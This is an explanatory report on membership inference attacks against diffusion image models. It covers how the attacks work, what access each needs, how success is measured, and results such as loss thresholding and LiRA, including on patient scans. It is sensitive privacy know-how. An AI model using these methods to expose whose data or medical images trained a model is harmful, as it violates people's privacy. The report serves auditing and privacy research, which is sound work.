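# Membership inference against diffusion image models: how the attacks work and what access each one needs

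## Membership inference, diffusion models and the three levels of access

A membership inference attack tests whether a given image was in the training set of a machine-learning model. The person running the test has the image and some way of using the trained model, called the target model, but doesn't have the list of training images, which developers of image generators typically do not disclose. Models tend to behave a little differently on images from their training set (members) than on comparable images from outside it (non-members), and the test relies on this difference.

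Membership inference is older than image generators. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that an analyst can tell whether a pooled sample contains one person's DNA, even when that person contributed less than 0.1% of it. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, asked the same question about the records used to train a machine learning model. They attacked classifiers they had trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services, including one built on hospital discharge records. Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, became a target some years later.

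The harm from a successful attack depends on who is in the training set. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* that learning that someone's record helped to train a model of the general population may be benign, but learning that it helped to train a model that predicts how patients respond to cancer immunotherapy reveals that the person has cancer. Diffusion models raise the same worry because hospitals would like to use them to share synthetic scans in place of real ones. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained such models on CT, MR and X-ray collections of between 242 and 10,000 scans, then generated as many synthetic scans as each training set held. On average, 37.2% of the real scans had near-copies in the output. This is worse than a membership leak because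 it exposes the scan itself. A membership attack can succeed when the model retains much less of a scan, but the attacker must already have that scan.

The same test also helps people who want to check up on a developer. An artist could use it to find out whether a company trained on their paintings, and someone who has asked for their photographs to be deleted could use it to see whether the model still reflects them. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) gives both uses as reasons for the work. Regulators have an interest too. European data protection law applies only to personal data, so a developer has much to gain from showing that a model is anonymous. Slides from the secretariat of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) list tests of the model's resistance to membership inference among the evidence for such a claim.

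### The security game

Researchers define success through a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker. The usual version comes from Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*:

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some distribution of images and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On one side, they pick an image at random from the training set. On the other, they draw a fresh image from the same distribution, one that is not in the training set.
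3. The challenger hands this image to the attacker without revealing the coin.
4. The attacker queries the model, may also draw further images from the distribution, and guesses which way the coin fell.

The attacker nearly always computes a single score for the image and compares it with a threshold. In most attacks on diffusion models, a low score counts as evidence of membership. The attacks differ mainly in what the score measures.

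To play the game in a laboratory, researchers randomly split a dataset into members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues trained a classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The split is random because if members and non-members come from different sources, an attack can win by telling the sources apart, without detecting anything about training. In *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) find this fault in earlier work that took its members from LAION, a huge scrape of captioned web images, and its non-members from the curated MS-COCO collection. The two datasets differ in the objects they show and in how densely the captions describe them.

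The coin flip makes half of all challenge images members. This is convenient for scoring attacks, but an artist with a hard drive full of pictures has no reason to expect that half of them were in the training set.

### What a diffusion model computes

The standard recipe is that of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. It begins with a fixed rule for spoiling an image:

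x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the clean image and ε is Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each pixel value. The noise level t, also called the timestep, runs from 0 (clean) to T (almost pure noise). ᾱ_t depends only on t and falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. Ho and colleagues set T to 1,000. On their schedule, the image has a weight of about 0.95 at t = 100 and the noise has a weight of 0.32. At t = 500 the weights are roughly 0.28 and 0.96, and at t = 1,000 the image's weight is 0.006.

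The model proper is a neural network, the denoiser, written ε_θ(x_t, t), where θ stands for its weights. It takes a noisy image and a noise level and predicts the noise. One training step goes as follows. The program picks a training image, a random t and a random ε, mixes them by the formula above, runs the denoiser on the result, and adjusts the weights so as to shrink the squared error between the true noise and the prediction:

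loss = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² over training images, noise levels and noise draws

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. The version by Ho and colleagues takes 1,000 passes through the network per picture.

An attacker who can call the denoiser directly doesn't need all those passes. The mixing formula reaches any noise level in one step, so the attacker can add known noise to a suspect image, run the denoiser once and measure the prediction error. Training lowers this error on members, but also on images that resemble them, because the model generalizes. Membership inference therefore depends on whether the error is detectably lower on members than on similar non-members.

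Running a denoiser on full-size pictures takes a lot of computation, so Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the whole procedure into a compressed space. A separate network, the encoder, turns the picture x into a much smaller array of numbers, the latent z_0. At a downsampling factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. The model adds noise to the latent and denoises it there, and a decoder turns the final result back into a picture. A text encoder converts the caption y into numbers τ(y), which the denoiser also takes as input. The loss is then the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖². Stable Diffusion, the best-known openly released image generator, is a model of this kind.

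Both additions affect membership inference. The encoder discards fine detail before the denoiser runs, and Qi and colleagues argue that small changes to the pixels mostly disappear at that stage. The caption is never noised. Because the model learned from pairs of images and captions, its error on a member image can depend on whether the attacker supplies the original caption.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

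How much an attack can measure depends on what the attacker can send to the model and what comes back.

| Access | What the attacker sends | What the attacker receives |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts or images | Finished images, nothing else |
| Grey-box | A noisy image and a noise level, both freely chosen | The denoiser's output: the full array of predicted noise |
| White-box | Any input, run on the attacker's own copy of the weights | Every output, plus gradients and internal activations |

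A customer of a commercial image service has black-box access. Qi and colleagues assume an attacker who can submit text prompts one after another and collect the resulting images, but cannot see the weights or any intermediate state.

Do and Alabi illustrate the grey-box case with two examples. In the first, the attacker sends the clean suspect image with the label t = 10 and gets back one array of predicted noise, which counts as one query. In the second, the attacker mixes ten different noise samples into separate copies of the image at level 10, sends all ten and gets ten arrays back, which counts as ten queries. The first example shows that the attacker can submit an image that doesn't have the amount of noise they declare. They cannot read the weights, look inside the network or compute gradients. For a latent model, Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion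 Models*, also let the attacker use the public encoder, which is needed to produce the latent they send.

White-box access adds the gradient of the loss, which measures how the error on a suspect image would change if each weight were adjusted slightly. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats to these models, notes that such access is common in the open-source community, where anyone can download the code and weights.

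An attacker with the weights can run any grey-box attack, and a grey-box attacker who also has the decoder can run black-box attacks by calling the denoiser repeatedly to generate finished images. Authors define "grey-box" differently, but this report uses all three terms as defined in the table. A query is one forward pass through the denoiser, except in a black-box attack, where it is one generated image. A single image may take dozens or hundreds of passes, so a black-box query takes far more computation.

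### What an attacker may need besides access

Two attacks with the same access can still ask for very different things, and the label alone does not reveal it.

Nearly every attack needs a calibration set of images whose membership the attacker already knows, to choose the threshold and often the noise level. Do and Alabi give their attacker labelled members and non-members of the target model itself. As they say, this reveals nothing about the challenge image, but it is still a generous assumption because the attacker must already know part of the training set. Non-members are easy to find, since any picture made after the training date will do. Joseph and Hoshen (2026), in *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, likewise tune their attack and several of its rivals on a separate split of the data.

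Some attacks also require shadow models, which the attacker trains on data of their own choosing to learn how a model responds to members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues built their strongest attack on classifiers this way. Diffusion models take far more computation to train. Rombach and colleagues put the training of the most powerful ones of their day, which worked directly on pixels, at 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. Few attackers will spend that much computation on one model, let alone dozens. Rao and colleagues and Do and Alabi both rule out shadow models.

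An attack on a text-to-image model may also need the image's caption. Rao and colleagues give the denoiser the text paired with the query image. A researcher working from a public dataset has that text, but a photographer whose picture was scraped from the web into the training set may not know what text accompanied it.

An earlier checkpoint is the rarest of these resources and a very useful one. When a developer trains an existing model further on a small new collection, an attacker with both versions can compare their errors on the same image. Joseph and Hoshen use this comparison to audit such fine-tuned models. They acknowledge that it does not help with the original training set, because there is usually no earlier version to compare against.

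### Measuring success

At any threshold, an attack has a true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members it flags as members, and a false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it wrongly flags as members. A looser threshold raises both. Papers on diffusion models usually summarize this trade-off with three metrics.

- **AUC** is the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect attack 1.
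- **ASR**, the attack success rate, is the best balanced accuracy over all thresholds: the maximum of ½ · (TPR + 1 − FPR). Guessing again gives 0.5.
- **TPR at 1% FPR** is the share of members caught when the threshold is strict enough that at most 1% of non-members are wrongly flagged. Guessing gives 1%.

AUC and ASR measure average performance, which Carlini and colleagues argue is the wrong way to judge an attack. They imagine one attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, and another that is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first exposes anyone. They also tested a simple attack that flags images with low loss as members. Against their CIFAR-10 classifier, it reached a balanced accuracy of 60%, but it was good only at recognising non-members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where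 its predictions should be most reliable, only 48% were members.

The gap appears in diffusion models as well. When Joseph and Hoshen thresholded the training loss of a model trained on CIFAR-10, they got an AUC of 0.85 but caught only 7% of members at 1% FPR. The choice of metric can also change which attack ranks higher. In the same experiments, a grey-box attack called PIA had a higher AUC than its variant PIAN (0.92 versus 0.89) but a lower TPR at 1% FPR (26% versus 31%).

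An attack's overall AUC can also hide large differences between individuals. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 diagnostic classifiers on each of seven medical datasets and computed a separate AUC for every patient. For a few patients the attack was almost always right, even though the AUC over all records was close to guessing. The spread may differ for diffusion models, but an overall AUC can hide it in the same way.

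The membership inference game makes members and non-members equally likely, but in a real audit members may be rare, and then even an attack with a low FPR can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 candidate images, of which 100 were in the training set, with an attack that has a TPR of 10% at 1% FPR. The attack flags 10 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members. About 9% of the 109 flagged images are members, which is better than the 1% in the original pool but too low to support an accusation. If half of the 10,000 images had been members, the same attack would have flagged 500 members and 50 non-members, and 91% of the flagged images would have been members. In the first case, even an attack that caught all 100 members would still flag 99 non-members at the same FPR. Only a lower FPR would reduce these false alarms, which is one reason Carlini and colleagues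 prefer to report results at an FPR of 0.1% or below.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that even a low laboratory FPR does not make these attacks valid proof in a dispute over a single picture. A laboratory FPR is the share of many non-member images that one fixed model gets wrong. A judge would need to know how often a model trained without the contested picture would score it as low as the accused model does. Zhang and colleagues describe a picture on which half of all models would show a low loss without having trained on it, while every other non-member shows a high loss. The measured FPR is then zero, although the chance of a false accusation over that picture is one half. Estimating that chance would require retraining the model many times without the picture, which no outsider can do for a large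 commercial system.

Zhang and colleagues accept three other kinds of proof. The first is extracting a substantial part of the work from the model, which they assume would almost never happen if the model had not trained on it. This needs no preparation by the owner. The other two require the owner to add a watermark or a randomly chosen variation, known as a canary, before publication. Suppose the owner picks one version of a work at random from 1,000 equally likely versions and publishes only that one. If the model did not train on it, the chance that the model ranks it first among the 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. This bound requires neither retraining nor knowledge of the training set, but the method cannot be used for pictures that are already online.

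## Attacks built for classifiers and GANs, and why they fail on diffusion models

An image classifier is an easy target for membership inference because it takes the suspect image as input and returns a probability, or confidence score, for each possible class. Classifiers tend to be more confident and more accurate on images they were trained on. An image generator takes random noise or a prompt and returns a new image, which may have nothing to do with the one the attacker is asking about, so the attacker gets no comparable score. Researchers attacking the generators of the late 2010s mostly looked for a substitute for the confidence score. In 2023, those substitutes were found to work poorly on diffusion models.

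### Classifiers and their confidence scores

A confidence score of 97% means little until the attacker knows what scores the model gives to non-members. In the attack of Shokri and colleagues, the attacker finds out by building models whose training sets they do know:

1. The attacker gathers data that resembles the target's training set and trains several shadow models on it, with the same kind of network and training procedure as the target, or through the same commercial service.
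2. They run each shadow model on its own training records and on an equal number of other records, and label the resulting lists of scores "in" or "out".
3. They train an attack classifier on these labelled lists. There is one for each class, because the typical pattern of scores differs between classes.
4. They send the suspect record to the target and pass the scores that come back to the attack classifier for the record's class.

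Shokri and colleagues trained 100 shadow models for CIFAR-10 and 20 for a dataset of shopping histories. An attacker without suitable data can generate it by altering random records until the target classifies them confidently, which took about 156 queries per shopping record. Shokri and colleagues warn that this search may fail for high-resolution images. The later attack in *ML-Leaks* (2018) uses only one shadow model and works without knowing the target's structure.

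The attack worked better when the target overfitted more, meaning that its accuracy was higher on its training data than on new data by a wider margin. One model, trained through Google's service to sort shoppers into 100 groups, was right on 99.9% of its training records but only about 66% of others. Of the records the attack flagged, 93.5% were members (guessing would give 50%). When the model sorted shoppers into only two groups, the accuracy gap shrank to 1.5 percentage points and the attack did no better than guessing.

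Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, turned this link into a formula. Their attacker queries the model once and computes its loss ℓ on the record, which they assume never exceeds some constant B. The attacker then answers "non-member" with probability ℓ/B and "member" otherwise. The chance of flagging a record is therefore 1 − ℓ/B, and subtracting the average for non-members from the average for members gives

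TPR − FPR = (average loss on new data − average loss on training data) / B

The attacker's advantage is exactly proportional to the model's overfitting. In experiments on image classifiers, Yeom and colleagues instead used a simple threshold, comparing each image's loss with the average training loss, which developers often publish. On CIFAR-10, 69% of the images this attack flagged were members, compared with 72–74% for the attack with shadow models. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, with 87% for the threshold and over 99% for shadow models.

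Overfitting is enough for an attack to work, but it isn't necessary. Yeom and colleagues showed this with a sabotaged training program that hides coded records in the training set. Their classifiers of handwritten digits had a gap of under 2 points between training and test accuracy, yet an attacker who knew the code could identify nearly all members. Shokri and colleagues found a milder mismatch between overfitting and leakage in models that hadn't been sabotaged. One of their Amazon models overfitted more than the Google model but leaked less. A small gap between training and test performance is therefore weak evidence that a model is private.

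When a service hides the scores and returns only the most likely label, the simplest attack treats correctly classified records as members and the rest as non-members. Its accuracy is ½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2, or about 67% for the Google shopping model. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) instead measured how much an image must change before its label flips. Members tend to lie further from the boundary between classes, so their labels survive larger changes. On CIFAR-10 this attack did at least as well as one that used the confidence scores, and it also worked against defences that distort those scores. It needs many queries per image, however, and *OSLO* (2024) reports that such attacks struggle to reach a high TPR at a low FPR. Choquette-Choo and colleagues also found that every attack they tried, with or without scores,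 weakened as the training set grew.

### GANs and VAEs: looking for a substitute

Before diffusion models, the leading image generators were generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a random vector, the latent code z, into an image. The discriminator scores how likely an image is to be a real training image rather than the generator's output.

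The discriminator's score is the nearest thing a GAN has to a confidence score. *LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017) describes an attacker who runs all suspect images through the discriminator and flags the n with the highest scores, where n is the size of the training set. The target models were trained on a random 10% of CIFAR-10 or of a collection of faces, so guessing would find 10% of the members. The attack found every member of the CIFAR-10 subset when the target was DCGAN, a standard GAN design, trained for 400 passes over the subset. It found only 19% of members when the target was another design, BEGAN.

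An attacker without the discriminator can train their own GAN on pictures generated by the target and use its discriminator instead. This black-box attack found 37% of the members on CIFAR-10 and 40% on the faces, well above guessing but far below the original attack. It is more realistic than the original because, as Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019) point out in *GAN-Leaks*, developers normally throw the discriminator away once training ends.

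Another approach ignores the discriminator and asks whether the generator's pictures fall suspiciously close to the suspect image. Hayes and colleagues tried the average distance from many generated pictures and got nothing better than guessing. Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, had more success by counting only close matches. With n generated pictures g_1, …, g_n, their score is

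f(x) = (number of g_i within distance ε of x) / n

and here a high score counts as evidence of membership. They drew a million pictures per attack and compared them by their 40 main components of variation, because raw pixel distances are a poor guide to similarity. The targets included variational autoencoders (VAEs), generators that learn by compressing an image into a short code and rebuilding it. Against a VAE trained on 6,000 handwritten digits, the attack was right about 60% of the time on single images. When it had to say which of two sets of 100 images came from the training data, it was right almost every time. A regulator who suspects the misuse of a whole dataset would face this easier question.

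Hilprecht and colleagues also proposed an attack only for VAEs. The attacker feeds the suspect image through the VAE and measures how badly the model rebuilds it. The attack was right on about 70% of single digits and nearly all CIFAR-10 images, but it requires access to the whole model, including the part that compresses the image.

Chen and colleagues looked for the single best match that the generator can produce, and scored the suspect image by its distance from that match. How well the attacker can search depends on their access. If they can only collect finished pictures, they take the nearest one. If they can choose the latent code, they can try codes one after another and keep improving the match. With the generator's weights, they can follow gradients to the code

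z* = the z that minimizes L(x, G(z))

where G(z) is the generated picture and L measures its difference from x in pixels and in visual features. Some pictures are hard for any generator to reproduce, so Chen and colleagues subtract the error of a second GAN that the attacker trains on other data. This raised the AUC in every setting.

On GANs trained with up to 512 celebrity faces, even the black-box attack, which uses only generated images, had an AUC above 0.95. It became less successful as the training set grew. The white-box attack still worked at 20,000 faces, and its AUC was at least 0.03 higher than the black-box attack's. For classifiers, however, Chen and colleagues cite work in which access to the weights gave attacks almost no advantage, a finding that a theorem also supports.

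### The same attacks on a diffusion model

In *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?*, Duan, Kong and colleagues (2023) ran these attacks on the diffusion model of Ho and colleagues. They trained it on half of CIFAR-10's training images (25,000) and kept the other 25,000 as non-members. They had to adapt two of the attacks. LOGAN needs a discriminator, which a diffusion model doesn't have, so they trained a GAN as a shadow model to supply one. White-box GAN-Leaks was impractical because each step of the search for z* would have to backpropagate through every denoising pass. They replaced the search with DDIM inversion, which moves an image to a noisier state using the model's own predictions instead of random noise. The model then regenerates the image from the resulting latent code, and the reconstruction error is the score.

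| Attack | What the attacker uses | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| LOGAN, with a substitute discriminator | Generated images and a GAN of their own | 0.544 |
| Over-Representation, a later GAN attack | Generated images | 0.532 |
| GAN-Leaks, black-box | Generated images | 0.507 |
| Monte Carlo | Generated images | 0.505 |
| GAN-Leaks, white-box, with DDIM codes | The model itself | 0.615 |

Attack success rate (ASR) is computed with the best threshold, chosen after seeing the results, so even a score unrelated to membership tends to give an ASR slightly above 0.5. The Monte Carlo attack and black-box GAN-Leaks were essentially unable to tell members from non-members.

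The AUC of 0.615 for white-box GAN-Leaks is better read as an estimate of what an attacker with unlimited computation might get on CIFAR-10 than as a theoretical upper bound, as Duan and colleagues describe it. DDIM inversion doesn't necessarily find the code with the smallest error, and the smallest error need not separate members best. On two of the three other datasets tested, the same procedure had an AUC of about 0.46, which can't be an upper bound because random guessing gets 0.5. Even on CIFAR-10, the attack identified only 2.8% of members at 1% FPR.

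### Why they failed

One explanation Duan and colleagues offer is the size of the training set, and the evidence for it is good. Hayes and colleagues trained on 10% of their data, as did Hilprecht and colleagues, who did so "to provoke overfitting". When Hilprecht and colleagues raised the share from 10% to 40% of the digits, or 24,000 images, the Monte Carlo attack's accuracy on single images fell from 60% to 51%. The attack scored almost exactly the same on the diffusion model with 25,000 images, although Hilprecht and colleagues were attacking a VAE.

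In *Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*, Matsumoto, Miura and Yanai (2023) made a more direct comparison by training a diffusion model and a DCGAN on 12,000 images each and running black-box GAN-Leaks on both. On CIFAR-10 the AUC was 0.503 for the diffusion model and 0.497 for the GAN, and results on celebrity faces were similar. GAN-Leaks also fails on GANs with this much training data, so its failure on diffusion models does not show that diffusion models are more private than GANs.

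Duan and colleagues also argue that diffusion models generalize better, so the images they generate are no closer to members than to non-members. They tested this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that a recognition network extracts from two collections of images. A lower FID means the collections are more similar. The FID was 9.66 between generated images and members and 9.85 between generated images and non-members, with 25,000 generated images in each comparison. This small difference explains why attacks that look for nearby images had so little signal to use. But FID compares whole collections, and a few hundred copied images among 25,000 might barely change it. Dar and colleagues found near-copies of patient scans, which shows that generated images can lie very close to members when a diffusion model trains on a small collection. Later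 attacks detect members of larger training sets from finished images alone, so black-box access does not by itself explain why the earlier attacks failed.

The remaining explanation is that the old attacks use nothing specific to diffusion models. LOGAN is the clearest example, because its strongest version needs a discriminator, which diffusion models don't have. Using the GAN's own discriminator, Matsumoto and colleagues got an AUC of 0.778 on their CIFAR-10 GAN. Thresholding the diffusion model's training loss gave 0.552. They call this second attack white-box, although it needs only the denoiser's output. The gap was smaller on faces (0.699 for the GAN and 0.635 for the diffusion model), and with 6,000 faces or fewer the diffusion model was more vulnerable. The GAN and diffusion figures come from different attacks, so they don't establish which kind of model retains more about its training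 images. The lack of a discriminator also matters less in practice than these numbers suggest, because an attacker would rarely have a released GAN's discriminator either.

The older attacks did not use the denoiser. The VAE attack of Hilprecht and colleagues did well because a VAE, unlike a GAN's generator, accepts the suspect image as input, so the attacker can score how the VAE handles that image. A denoiser also accepts the suspect image, at any noise level the attacker chooses. SecMI, an attack by Duan and colleagues that queries the denoiser, reached an ASR of 0.811 on the same CIFAR-10 model on which the Monte Carlo attack had failed.

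## The first diffusion attacks: thresholding the training loss

In early 2023, several research groups working independently applied the loss threshold of Yeom and colleagues to diffusion models. The attacker mixes noise ε into the suspect image x_0 at a chosen level t, sends the result x_t to the denoiser, and computes the training loss for that one image:

L(x_0, t, ε) = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

The attacker classifies an image as a member of the training set if its training loss at timestep t falls below a threshold. The attack requires grey-box access, one query per noise draw, and a calibration set for choosing t and the threshold.

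### Noise levels and noise draws

The loss separates members from non-members best at intermediate values of t. There, the noise hides enough of the image that the denoiser has to estimate what is underneath, which it can do more accurately if it was trained on that image. At the noisy end, the mixture contains almost nothing of the image, so a network that simply returned its input would predict the noise almost perfectly for members and non-members alike. At the clean end, the noise is so faint that it is hard to distinguish from fine texture. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, its weight at t = 1 is 0.01 on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1, which is about one step of the usual 256 brightness levels. Having trained on the image helps there only if the network has retained it to about that precision.

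Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, explain the same pattern differently. They conjecture that predicting the noise is easy for every image at low noise levels and too difficult at high ones. Recovering the clean image does get harder as noise increases, but predicting the noise gets easier. Under both explanations, the noise levels useful for the attack are in the middle of the range.

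The score also varies with the random draw of ε, because each draw hides different details of the image and so produces a different loss. If these fluctuations are larger than the gap between members and non-members, the attacker learns little from a single draw. Averaging over n independent draws shrinks the random part by a factor of √n, so 20 draws shrink it by a factor of about 4.5 but require 20 queries. Averaging doesn't reduce the variation that arises because some images are harder to denoise than others.

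### Matsumoto and colleagues: intermediate noise leaks most

Matsumoto and colleagues compared this attack on a diffusion model with the discriminator attack on a GAN. The attack on the GAN had the higher AUC, but at 1% FPR, which attack did better depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the attacks identified 1.5% of the diffusion model's members and 6.5% of the GAN's. On CelebA's celebrity faces, they identified 2.9% and 2.6%. The diffusion model was DDIM, which trains like the model of Ho and colleagues but generates images in fewer steps.

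Matsumoto and colleagues then ran the loss attack at every 25th noise level. The AUC peaked at t = 350 for a model with one noise schedule and at t = 200 for a model with another. Both values correspond to about the same amount of noise, since ᾱ_t is roughly 0.7 at each, giving the image a weight of 0.84 and the noise a weight of 0.55. A value of t that works on one model may therefore be a poor choice for a model with a different schedule. Averaging the loss over all noise levels weakened the attack, lowering the AUC on faces from 0.636 to 0.597.

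The size of the training set had a much larger effect than the noise level.

| Training images | Loss attack, AUC on CIFAR-10 | Loss attack, AUC on faces | Generated images only, AUC on CIFAR-10 | Generated images only, AUC on faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.762 |
| 6,000 | 0.801 | 0.973 | 0.499 | 0.497 |
| 12,000 | 0.552 | 0.635 | 0.503 | 0.503 |

Both the size of the training set and the number of passes over it change from row to row, because Matsumoto and colleagues kept the total amount of training constant. The model with 600 images trained on each one 20 times as often as the model with 12,000. Repetition has its own effect, since the AUC rose roughly in a straight line as training went from 300 to 700 passes with the set fixed at 12,000 images.

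With 600 images, an attacker who saw only the model's finished pictures also did better when the model used more denoising steps. On CIFAR-10, the AUC rose from 0.781 at 10 steps to 0.986 at 50.

### Hu and Pang: perfect scores on a thousand faces

The most dramatic early results came from very small training sets. Hu and Pang (2023), in *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models*, trained four kinds of diffusion model on 1,000 photographs of faces, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Two of them, DDPM (the model of Ho and colleagues) and SMLD, use 1,000 separate noise levels. The other two, VPSDE and VESDE, let the noise level vary continuously. Against DDPM, the loss attack gave these results:

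| Noise level t | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.01% FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4% | 21.1% | 78.3% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 | 99.5% | 72.5% | 99.3% |
| 600 | 18.8% | 2.3% | 81.2% |
| 800 | 2.5% | 0.3% | 52.8% |
| 999 | 1.7% | 0.0% | 52.5% |

At t = 600 a person can't make out the face, but the attack was still right four times out of five. The attack also reached a perfect TPR at 0.01% FPR on the two continuous models, at the noise levels where it worked best. Its highest on SMLD was 76%.

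Hu and Pang's experiment was too small to support the figure of 100% at 0.01% FPR. They tested 1,000 non-members, so the smallest nonzero false-positive rate they could observe was 0.1%. The result means that every member had a lower loss than all 1,000 non-members. Observing no false positives in a sample of that size is compatible with an actual rate as high as about 0.3%.

Hu and Pang's other attack uses the likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to an image. To compute it, the attacker follows a deterministic path from the image to pure noise, takes the density of the end point under a Gaussian, and corrects for how much the path stretches or squeezes the space around it. A high likelihood counts as evidence of membership. The attacker doesn't have to choose a noise level, but the correction normally requires differentiating the denoiser's output with respect to its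 input, which requires a copy of the weights. Hu and Pang assume that the attacker can obtain the likelihood. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the attack identified all of SMLD's members, 98% of VPSDE's, 71% of DDPM's and 23% of VESDE's.

Hu and Pang also trained SMLD on 1,000 retina scans from patients with diabetic retinopathy, so identifying a scan as a training member reveals the patient's diagnosis. In the published version of their paper, *Loss and Likelihood Based Membership Inference of Diffusion Models*, the likelihood attack reaches a TPR of 99.9% at 0.01% FPR, and the loss attack reaches 40% at the best noise level listed.

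Both attacks weakened quickly as the training set grew. At t = 200 and a 10% false-positive rate, the loss attack on DDPM identified 100% of members with 1,000 training faces, more than 65% with 10,000, and about 15% with 30,000. Guessing would identify 10%. With 30,000 faces, the likelihood attack performed close to guessing. Hu and Pang trained every model for 500,000 steps, so, as in the experiments of Matsumoto and colleagues, images in smaller training sets were also repeated more often.

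Hu and Pang nevertheless argue that an attacker could identify some of the 30,000 faces as members with complete confidence, because at t = 250 about 0.01% of members, or three images, had a lower loss than any non-member. But even if loss had nothing to do with membership, the three lowest losses among equal numbers of members and non-members would all belong to members one time in eight.

### LiRA: a separate comparison for every image

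The plain attack applies the same loss threshold to every image, but images differ widely in how hard they are to denoise. A photo of a clear blue sky that was not in the training set can easily have a lower loss than a cluttered street scene that was. Joseph and Hoshen found that the loss distributions of CIFAR-10 members and non-members overlap by 45% even at the noise level that separates them best.

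The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues had developed for classifiers, compares an image only with itself. Nasr and colleagues adapted it to diffusion models:

1. Train many shadow models, each on a random part of a pool of images that includes the suspect image.
2. Compute the suspect image's loss under every shadow model. Put the losses from models that trained on it in one group (IN) and the rest in another (OUT).
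3. Fit a Gaussian to each group, with means μ_in and μ_out and variances σ²_in and σ²_out.
4. Compute the image's loss l* under the target model and the ratio

Λ = N(l*; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(l*; μ_out, σ²_out)

where N(l; μ, σ²) is the height of the Gaussian curve at l. A ratio above 1 means that the observed loss is more typical of models that trained on the image. The attacker can demand a higher ratio to reduce false alarms. A hard image no longer looks like a non-member just because its loss is high, since its OUT losses are high as well.

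Nasr and colleagues trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so about eight models had trained on any given image. LiRA worked best at timesteps t between 50 and 300, and at t = 100 it identified 71% of members at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR). On the same kind of model, LiRA had an AUC of 0.982, compared with 0.613 for the plain loss threshold.

They then averaged the loss over up to 20 noise draws. They also averaged it over mirror images, because the training program had flipped pictures at random. At the stricter FPR of 0.1%, the two changes together raised the TPR from 7% to 44%. For comparison, they cite a TPR below 20% at 1% FPR for attacks on the best classifiers, and suggest that longer training explains part of the difference. As training went on and the models' pictures improved, the TPR at 1% FPR rose from 7% to nearly 100%. Nasr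 and colleagues take this as a sign that better models will be less private, but the later versions had also trained on each image more times.

Membership leaked for far more images than the models reproduced. Generating about a million pictures from the 16 models produced near-copies of 1,280 training images, or 2.5% of the dataset. The images that LiRA detected most easily looked very different from the rest of CIFAR-10. The hardest to detect were all duplicates. If one copy is in the training set and the other is not, the model has still trained on that picture, so it isn't useful to ask which copy was a member.

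Reported AUCs for the plain loss attack on CIFAR-10 range from 0.552 (Matsumoto and colleagues) to 0.85 (Joseph and Hoshen, who averaged over 20 queries). The target models were trained for different lengths of time and on different numbers of images, so neither number is a general measure of the attack. On Tiny ImageNet and STL-10, two other collections of small photographs, Joseph and Hoshen got an AUC of only 0.64 and identified fewer than 3% of members at 1% FPR.

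### What LiRA costs

When querying the target model, LiRA needs no more access than the plain threshold, because it uses the same loss. But the attacker must also train shadow models, which takes a lot of computation because each one is a complete diffusion model. The attacker must know enough about the target's design and training procedure to imitate them. In these experiments, the shadow models' training data also came from the same 50,000 images as the target's, an ideal source that an outsider would rarely have.

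*White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (2023) points out that this form of the attack, known as online LiRA, also requires more shadow models for each new suspect image, because no existing one has trained on it. Nasr and colleagues spread the computation by testing many images from a known pool together, which a photographer with one picture to check cannot do.

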